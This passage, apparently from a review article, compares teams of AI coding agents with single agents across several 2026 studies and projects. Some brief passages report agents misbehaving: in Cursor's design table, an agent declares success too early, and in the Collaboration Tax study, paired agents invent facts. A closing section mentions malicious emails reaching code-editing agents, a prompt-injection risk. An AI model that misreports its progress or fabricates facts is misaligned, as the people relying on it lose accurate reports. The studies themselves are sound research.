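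Much of this is due to the tasks. In nine out of ten, the two features change nearly the same files, so there is no sensible way to divide the files between the agents. Agents may also be more careful about ownership when they expect trouble. The colliding tasks in ParallACT also share code, but naming an owner was associated with fewer conflicts there.

A claim on a region of code can also be wrong if it is made before the work starts. In CooperBench's *CooperAgents* (2026), a planner divided closely connected tasks into separate regions of the code, but 12 of 14 merges still conflicted because nobody knew exactly which lines each agent would need until it had written the code. *Claim Plane* (2026) proposes claims that the harness enforces and that can grow or shrink during the work. It is mainly a design so far, with a larger test on 30 pairs of CooperBench features still to come.

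### Tests on the combined program

Whatever the agents have agreed, a team still has to test their patches together, and the number of combinations grows quickly. Sixteen patches form 120 pairs, and 1,024 form more than half a million. A team can instead merge one patch at a time and test the result, as CAID does, but then each patch has to wait for the ones before it. *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents* (2026) finds that information about how a repository's versions descend from one another helps to choose which combinations to test first.

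A test can also carry one agent's requirement to the next. In CooperBench's June experiments, the first of two agents wrote a small program that checked its feature and left the program in the repository. The second agent had to keep this check passing while it added its own feature. In the shop, the first agent would leave a check that "03/04/2026" on a French order means 3 April, and the second agent would notice at once if its work on times of day broke that.

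On 14 closely connected tasks, the check raised the number solved from 5 to 8. In all three additional tasks, the second agent had broken the first agent's feature when there was no check. On another 14 tasks where this problem didn't occur, the number solved fell from 9 to 8, and on ten mixed tasks it fell from 5 to 4. The check therefore seems to fix one particular fault and otherwise add a little work. Each result comes from a single run, so even the gain of three tasks is tentative.

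The agents in these tests worked one after the other. Agents working in parallel solved 2 of the first 14 tasks, and 3 when they had similar checks and an extra agent to repair the merged program. Across 28 tasks, there were 7 cases where dividing the work between parallel agents broke features that a single agent had built successfully, and no such cases when agents took turns.

As a compromise, the same team had agents work in parallel first and take turns only if the harness found that their patches didn't merge. On 20 CooperBench tasks, the patches never merged cleanly, so the agents always had to take turns and the parallel attempt was wasted. On a small job with independent parts, the parallel agents finished in half the time. This method lets a team find out whether its work is separable without having to predict it.

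### Cursor's browser project

Builders of very large teams of agents have had to find ways to organize them that work for days without supervision. Lin's January 2026 account of Cursor's browser describes a system of planners, workers and a judge. Lin's longer follow-up, *Towards self-driving codebases*, describes how the project arrived at that system and what changed afterwards.

| Design | What went wrong |
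|---|---|
| One agent that received repeated prompts to continue | It lost track of the project and declared success too early |
| Equal agents that chose their own tasks and recorded them in a shared file | They spent most of their time waiting for the file, and nobody took on difficult work |
| A planner, a lead agent with workers, and a judge | Each cycle had to wait for the slowest worker, and the plan couldn't change in between |
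| A lead agent that also planned, with workers | It had too many jobs, and it stopped assigning work or did the work itself |
| Planners that divide the work among further planners, with isolated workers | Errors remained, but their number stayed small and steady |

A lock was meant to stop two agents from changing the shared file at once. Agents held the lock too long, forgot to release it, or tried to use it at the wrong moment, and twenty agents got about as much done as one to three. A version without locks reduced the waiting but not the confusion. With no one responsible for the whole project, the agents also preferred small, safe changes, according to the January account quoted in The Decoder.

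In the final design, planners create tasks but write no code. A planner can hand part of the project to another planner, which may divide it again. A worker completes one task in its own copy of the repository, then reports the result, any concerns and any departures from the plan to the planner that assigned the task. Workers don't communicate with each other, so the problems that Khatua and colleagues found in conversations can't arise between them, but the planners have to notice when two tasks don't fit together.

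Lin also removed a central agent that reviewed and merged all the work, because it became a bottleneck for hundreds of workers. Lin dropped the rule that every change had to leave the program free of errors, too. Under that rule, one small mistake halted the whole system, because many agents rushed to fix it and got in each other's way. When Lin allowed some errors, other agents usually corrected them soon afterwards. Lin suggests a final pass to repair any remaining errors before a release.

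At its peak, the system made about 1,000 changes an hour, but that only measures activity. Lin didn't compare the designs on the same task or intend the browser for outside use. The models also changed during the project, from Claude Opus 4.5 to GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The account is good evidence that a design can fail in the ways Lin describes, but weaker evidence that the final design is the best.

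### The compiler and the Linux kernel

The sixteen agents that wrote Carlini's C compiler claimed each task with a separate file, so they didn't have to wait for one shared file as Cursor's agents did. Carlini reports that merge conflicts were frequent and that the agents resolved them by themselves. As long as there were hundreds of failing tests, each agent could pick a different one.

The agents began to get in each other's way once the compiler was good enough to attempt the Linux kernel. Compiling the kernel is one large job, and it stopped at the first bug. All sixteen agents hit that bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes, so they achieved no more than one agent would have. Claiming tasks didn't prevent this, because there was in effect only one task to claim.

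Carlini solved this by changing the test so that GCC, an established compiler, compiled most of the kernel's files and the new compiler compiled the rest, which were chosen at random. If the kernel then failed, the bug had to involve one of the files given to the new compiler, and the agent could narrow it down further. Each agent had a different selection of files, so each found different bugs. Some bugs appeared only when the new compiler compiled two particular files together, and finding these required another search for pairs of files.

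Near the end of the two weeks, the agents frequently broke old functions while adding new ones. Carlini then set up continuous integration with stricter rules to keep changes that broke existing code out of the main version. Lin, by contrast, chose to tolerate errors. Carlini's rule is more practical for a compiler with thousands of ready-made tests and sixteen agents than for a browser with hundreds of agents. Even so, new features and repairs still broke existing code as the compiler approached the limits of what the model could do.

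The finished compiler has about 100,000 lines of code and can build a working Linux kernel for three kinds of processor, though for one of them it still relies on GCC for a small part. The project cost just under $20,000. Carlini didn't try the same job with one agent working alone.

### A thousand agents without an orchestrator

In *Agensh*, Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) ran up to 1,024 equal agents at Microsoft, despite Cursor's poor experience with that arrangement, because they expected any central orchestrator to become a bottleneck. Every agent has the same instructions apart from its number. It reads what the others have done, announces a task, works on its own branch, tests the result, merges it and starts again. If two announcements overlap, the agents are supposed to settle it by direct message. The harness delivers findings and direct messages when an agent next uses a shared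 tool, so they can arrive mid-task.

Zhan and colleagues gave agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol six hours to rebuild existing programs from scratch without internet access. They chose the five hardest of a benchmark's 200 programs, including the document converter pandoc.

| Agents | Tests passed, average of five programs | Tests passed, pandoc |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.3% | 33.9% |
| 8 | 20.7% | Not stated |
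| 32 | 26.5% | Not stated |
| 128 | 28.8% | 50.9% |
| 1,024 | Not tested | 55.1% |

Larger groups of agents passed more tests, unlike in CooperBench, which tested groups of two to four. These programs have between 100,000 and almost three million lines, so they contain far more independent work to divide than a pair of related features. The gains became small as groups grew, and on pandoc the last 896 agents added about four percentage points. Every agent had the full six hours, so larger groups also had much more total computing time.

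Larger groups developed ways of working that nobody had written into their instructions. In a group of eight agents, workers agreed on an interface and built separate parts to fit it. In a group of 32, several agents approved a change to the programming language PHP. When another agent found an input that broke the change, they withdrew their approval until the author fixed it.

When 128 agents worked on pandoc, two workers settled on a procedure for merging changes. One worker updated and tested its change, then sent the exact version number to another, which checked and merged it. Others adopted this procedure, but after some failures the agents changed it so that the second worker did the updating, testing and merging in one go. Zhan and colleagues don't explain the failures, but the main version can easily change between the first worker's test and the second worker's merge, and the new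 procedure would shorten that gap.

With 1,024 agents, several of those working on pandoc came to specialise in merging. An agent that had written a change would ask a few of them to merge it, hand it to the first that replied, and cancel the other requests. Lin had earlier removed a single merging agent because it held up all the others.

It isn't clear why equal agents succeeded here and failed at Cursor. The newer model may have been better at cooperating. The design also avoided Cursor's main problem, because announcements don't make other agents wait. Zhan and colleagues selected their examples of cooperation from the traces and didn't measure how much each one contributed. They also didn't run the same model under an orchestrator for comparison.

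## Is a team better than one agent with the same budget?

On most programming jobs that one agent can handle, a team with the same budget does no better and often does worse. In a November 2026 test on whole repositories, teams scored 1 to 5 percentage points higher than one agent but cost about three times as much. For the same money, one agent did at least as well. A team is easier to justify on jobs that run for many hours, or when speed matters more than cost. Sometimes a team is necessary because no single agent receives all the requests or is allowed to hold all the permissions.

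### What a fair comparison holds equal

Suppose the online shop gives the date bug to one agent and to a team of three, and only the team fixes it. The shop can credit the teamwork only if both had the same model, tools, information, number of tokens and time. If the team's tester could open old American orders and the single agent couldn't, the orders may explain the whole difference. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov cite a proof that a better result can't show better coordination when the two designs also differ in their tools, their documents or the length of their records.

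A team and a single agent usually can't be given both equal time and equal tokens. Three agents working in parallel for ten minutes use roughly as many tokens as one agent working for thirty. A good study therefore compares the team with a single agent twice, once with equal time and once with equal tokens.

An equal token limit doesn't guarantee equal token use. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026) cites a study of eight leading models in which token use on the same SWE-bench task varied up to thirtyfold between runs, so researchers need to repeat runs. Accuracy was highest at medium budgets, so one very long run may be a poor way for a single agent to use a team's budget.

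### Winning by trying more often

Suppose a developer agent writes a correct patch 40% of the time, and a test can recognise a correct patch. A team adds a reviewer whose comments are useless, but the developer also writes a new patch after each failed test, up to three patches in all. The team then fixes 1 − 0.6³, or 78%, of its bugs. The reviewer seems to have nearly doubled the success rate, but all the improvement comes from the extra attempts.

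| Arrangement | Most patches | Most reviews | Bugs fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, one attempt | 1 | 0 | 40% |
| Developer and useless reviewer | 3 | 3 | 78% |
| One agent, three attempts | 3 | 0 | 78% |
| One agent with the team's budget | 6 | 0 | 95% |

The last row assumes that a review costs as much as a patch, so the same money buys six patches. Real attempts aren't independent, because an agent that misreads the request once may well misread it again, so 95% is too optimistic. The method also needs a reliable test. Without one, somebody has to choose among the six patches, and a good reviewer could be worth the money. Still, Ishfaq and Melo cite research in which picking the best of several attempts often matched or beat a team with the same budget.

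### Where teams helped and where they hurt

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, compared one agent with four kinds of team. In the simplest, three agents worked separately and a program joined their results without comparing them. In the others, the agents debated, reported to an orchestrator, or did both. The study covered 260 combinations of model, arrangement and benchmark. The preprint, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), gives the average success rates:

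| Tasks | One agent | Best kind of team | Worst kind of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% | 55% |
| Web research | 32% | 35% | 21% |
| Office tasks | 63% | 66% | 56% |
| Crafting items in Minecraft | 57% | 35% | 17% |
| Repairing repositories (SWE-bench Verified) | 52% | 51% | 44% |
| Command-line jobs (Terminal-Bench) | 34% | 35% | 28% |

The financial questions divide naturally because one agent can read regulatory news while another reads company filings and a third looks at operations. By contrast, crafting an item in Minecraft may take only three steps (looking up the recipe, placing the material and crafting), each of which depends on the one before. One team assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory to a second and the crafting to a third, although the third could have done everything.

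On the two software benchmarks, teams brought little benefit on average, but they helped the weaker models and hurt the stronger ones. On SWE-bench Verified, the three models that solved fewer than 45% of the tasks alone rose from an average of 20% alone to 35% in teams. The other six fell from 68% to 56%. On Terminal-Bench, the weaker models rose from 24% to 27% in teams, and the stronger ones fell from 55% to 39%.

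Kim and colleagues estimate that extra agents are unlikely to help once one agent solves about 45% of the tasks. The rule was right for 94% of the combinations of model and software benchmark they checked. They call it a practical selection rule rather than a universal principle. That caution seems wise, because OpenAI's models averaged 46.5% alone on the financial questions, just above the threshold, and 79% with an orchestrator.

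Chance also exaggerates the software pattern. Each model attempted only 20 tasks per benchmark, so a model that was unlucky when working alone would look better in a team, and a lucky one would look worse. Luck is a less convincing explanation for the improvement in GPT-5 nano, which solved one SWE-bench task alone and five to seven with every kind of team.

It is unclear how equal the budgets were. Kim and colleagues describe them as matched, averaging 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt, but they report that teams took 1.6 to 6.2 times as many turns and count these as extra token use. The single agent could take ten steps, while each of the three agents under an orchestrator could take three steps in each of five rounds. If the teams did use more tokens, their losses on software are stronger evidence against them, and some of their gain on finance may come from the extra work. The budgets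 were also much smaller than those of current coding agents, which can spend several dollars on one repository.

### What two agents lose by splitting the information

*The Collaboration Tax* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures how much scores drop when two agents have to coordinate on 32 kinds of puzzle that one agent can usually solve. In a maze, for example, each agent sees about half of the map, and the two have to agree on a route by exchanging messages. The "tax" is the score of one agent with the whole puzzle minus the score of two copies of the same model with half each. The researchers tested 11 models, with 50 attempts at each kind of puzzle.

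On average, pairs scored 28% lower than a single agent. The drop was about half for the weakest models and much smaller for the strongest. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro did slightly better in pairs than alone on constraint puzzles, such as scheduling.

A second control helps to explain the loss. The researchers gave one agent both halves of the puzzle without merging them first:

| Puzzles | One agent, whole puzzle | One agent, both halves | Two agents, half each | Relative loss from pairing |
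|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial, such as mazes | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.43 | 44% |
| Relational, such as family trees | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 24% |
| Constraints, such as scheduling | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 15% |

A single agent could easily combine the halves, so most of the loss came from the conversation. Agents invented facts, didn't ask for what they were missing, proposed an answer before combining the halves, or accepted the other's answer without working it out again.

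Sun and colleagues then added four instructions to the prompt, one for each of these faults. The agents had to name the source of each claim, ask the partner a specific question early, write down the combined facts before proposing an answer, and redo the partner's reasoning before ending. This recovered about 38% of the loss. Without the instruction to redo the reasoning, the agents recovered only 10%. The conversations had fewer turns but 43% more text. In the online shop, the tester could follow the same advice by asking what `parse_date` returns instead of guessing from its name.

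The design favours the single agent because that agent always has all the information, so the study measures what a team loses by dividing information that one agent could hold. It can't show whether adding a reviewer with a fresh view is worthwhile. The tasks were also puzzles with one correct or best answer, whereas a pair of agents editing code can test the result.

### Building whole repositories at equal cost

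In *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026) compared a single agent with a team on real programming work. A Codex agent either worked alone or could start up to 20 helpers in the same workspace. The tasks were 30 Python libraries from NL2Repo and 30 programs from ProgramBench, chosen at random within each difficulty level. In ProgramBench, the agent must rebuild a program and can run the original to compare behaviour. The researchers saved the code every five minutes and ran hidden tests on each version, so they could compare scores at any given time or cost.

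In the table, the first figure in each pair is for one agent and the second for the team. All costs use the prices of GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Benchmark and model | Tests passed at the end | Cost | Minutes | Tests passed after $3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NL2Repo, GPT-5.6 Sol | 67.7% / 70.6% | $3.02 / $11.56 | 27 / 19 | 67.1% / 31.5% |
| ProgramBench, GPT-5.6 Sol | 76.2% / 77.4% | $5.69 / $18.32 | 39 / 40 | 67.6% / 0% |
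| ProgramBench, GPT-6 Sol | 69.5% / 71.0% | $1.77 / $5.52 | 18 / 24 | 67.9% / 39.9% |
| ProgramBench, GPT-6.1 Sol | 79.5% / 84.2% | $5.50 / $14.30 | 61 / 52 | 76.0% / 1.0% |

The team's lead is small compared with the usual variation in scores. With GPT-5.6 Sol, two runs of the same arrangement on the same ProgramBench task differed by about 7 points on average. With GPT-6.1 Sol, a single program accounts for 2.5 points of the team's 4.7-point lead. When GPT-5.6 Sol delegated to the smaller, cheaper GPT-5.6 Luna, the team scored lower than Sol alone on both benchmarks and cost more.

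These results agree with those of ParallACT and CooperBench, where one agent given both requests usually matched or beat a pair. But a single agent typically stops long before it has spent a team's budget, so its final score doesn't show how well it could do by using the rest. The results in favour of CAID and AECP have the same weakness, because nobody gave the single agent the extra money or tokens that those teams used.

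Lyu and colleagues tried to close this gap on 16 hard ProgramBench tasks. They told the single agent to try every command of the original program before writing code, and to check each recorded result before finishing. With GPT-5.6 Sol, these instructions raised the average score by 6.7 points and the cost by 50%. Helpers raised the score by 8.8 points and the cost by 275%. On one task, rebuilding a database tool called atlas, the agent scored 47% alone, 75% with the instructions and 77% with helpers. Most tasks gained much less, with a median gain of 1.3 points from the instructions and 4.9 from helpers.

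The instruction made little difference to the two newer models, and the average gain from helpers fell from 8.8 points with GPT-5.6 Sol to 6.0 with GPT-6 Sol and 2.8 with GPT-6.1 Sol. Lyu and colleagues link this decline to single agents checking their own work for longer. But the trend is less certain than it looks, because the median gain rose from 2.0 to 5.6 and then 8.4 points on the ten hard tasks in their random sample, which are among the same 16.

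### When the job lasts for hours

The best evidence for a team at equal cost comes from a test in which Lyu and colleagues had agents work on three hard programs and didn't let them stop. The single agent had up to 20 hours, while the team usually had four because it spent money several times faster. For the same spending, the single agent led early on all three programs. The team later overtook it on a program that displays differences between files and, slightly, on one that shrinks CSS files, but the single agent stayed ahead on a compiler. One of the team runs, using GPT-5.6 Sol, cost about $500.

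Part of the team's advantage may come from helpers starting with an empty record. After many hours, a single agent tended to keep making small edits to the same code, so the researchers gave its code to a new session of the same model, clearing the record every three hours. In all six comparisons, the new session progressed faster in its first hour than the old one did after resuming. In one, the old session spent its first hour on the single unfinished item in its notes, and six hours later it still passed only the same tests. New sessions checked the program more widely and passed 10 to 20 more tests within half an hour.

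In most of these comparisons, the team and the single agent finished with similar results, so the lasting benefit of a team is uncertain. A new team that started from the same code improved it sooner than the series of single sessions did, but it did no better for the same money.

The team's code was also better organised. For the program that displays differences, GPT-5.6 Sol alone wrote all 7,728 lines in one file, while the team split its code into 22 files. Newer models divide their code more even without a team. In these long runs, the median number of files from a single agent rose from one with GPT-5.6 Sol to 21 with GPT-6.1 Sol.

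### Which reasons for a team survive stronger models?

Speed is still a good reason to use a team when the parts of the program are independent. On NL2Repo, where the tests check each module separately, the team passed 47% of the tests after five minutes and the single agent passed 17%. On ProgramBench, both scored zero after five minutes and had almost the same score after 20, because the tests require a complete program and an agent has to write the code that connects the parts.

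A team saves less time on the same job when the model is faster. If half of a 60-minute job has to happen in sequence and three agents can share the other half, the team takes 30 + 30/3 = 40 minutes, plus the time to divide and combine the work. A stronger model that works three times as fast needs 20 minutes alone and just over 13 in a team. The team then saves less than seven minutes instead of 20, which may not be worth several times the cost. But stronger models can also take on larger jobs, which may contain more work to share.

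Starting a series of new sessions relieves a single agent's limited context window about as much as adding helpers does, which weakens the case for using a team to get around that limit. Stronger models haven't removed the need for new sessions, as GPT-6.1 Sol still got stuck in a long record.

Teams may also cope better with unreliable information. The Decoder reports on experiments in which structured teams beat a single agent when researchers badly distorted the input text. Teams gained more with weaker models, which agrees with the results of Kim and colleagues. The experiments involved only reasoning about text, so they are at best weak evidence that teams would handle misleading bug reports better.

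The benefit of separating permissions doesn't depend on how capable the model is. The shop might let one agent read customers' emails and another change the code, so that a malicious email can't directly reach an agent that can edit code. A stronger model with both permissions could do more damage. The tests in these studies measure whether the code works and don't cover such risks, so a single agent can score higher on them and still be the wrong choice for the shop.

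The hardest reason for using several agents to remove is that requests come from different people. If the shop can send both requests to one agent, it probably should. But two companies may not want to share an agent, and *The Collaboration Gap* (2025) predicts a steep increase in systems that combine independently developed agents. Stronger models lost less from pairing in the puzzles of Sun and colleagues. On CooperBench, though, pairs that could only exchange messages lost about as much with GPT-5.5 as with GPT-5. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* tested eight models in a game where agents gave up nothing by helping and were instructed to help, and found that more capable models didn't reliably cooperate more. People who need agents to work together therefore can't count on the next model to fix the problem.
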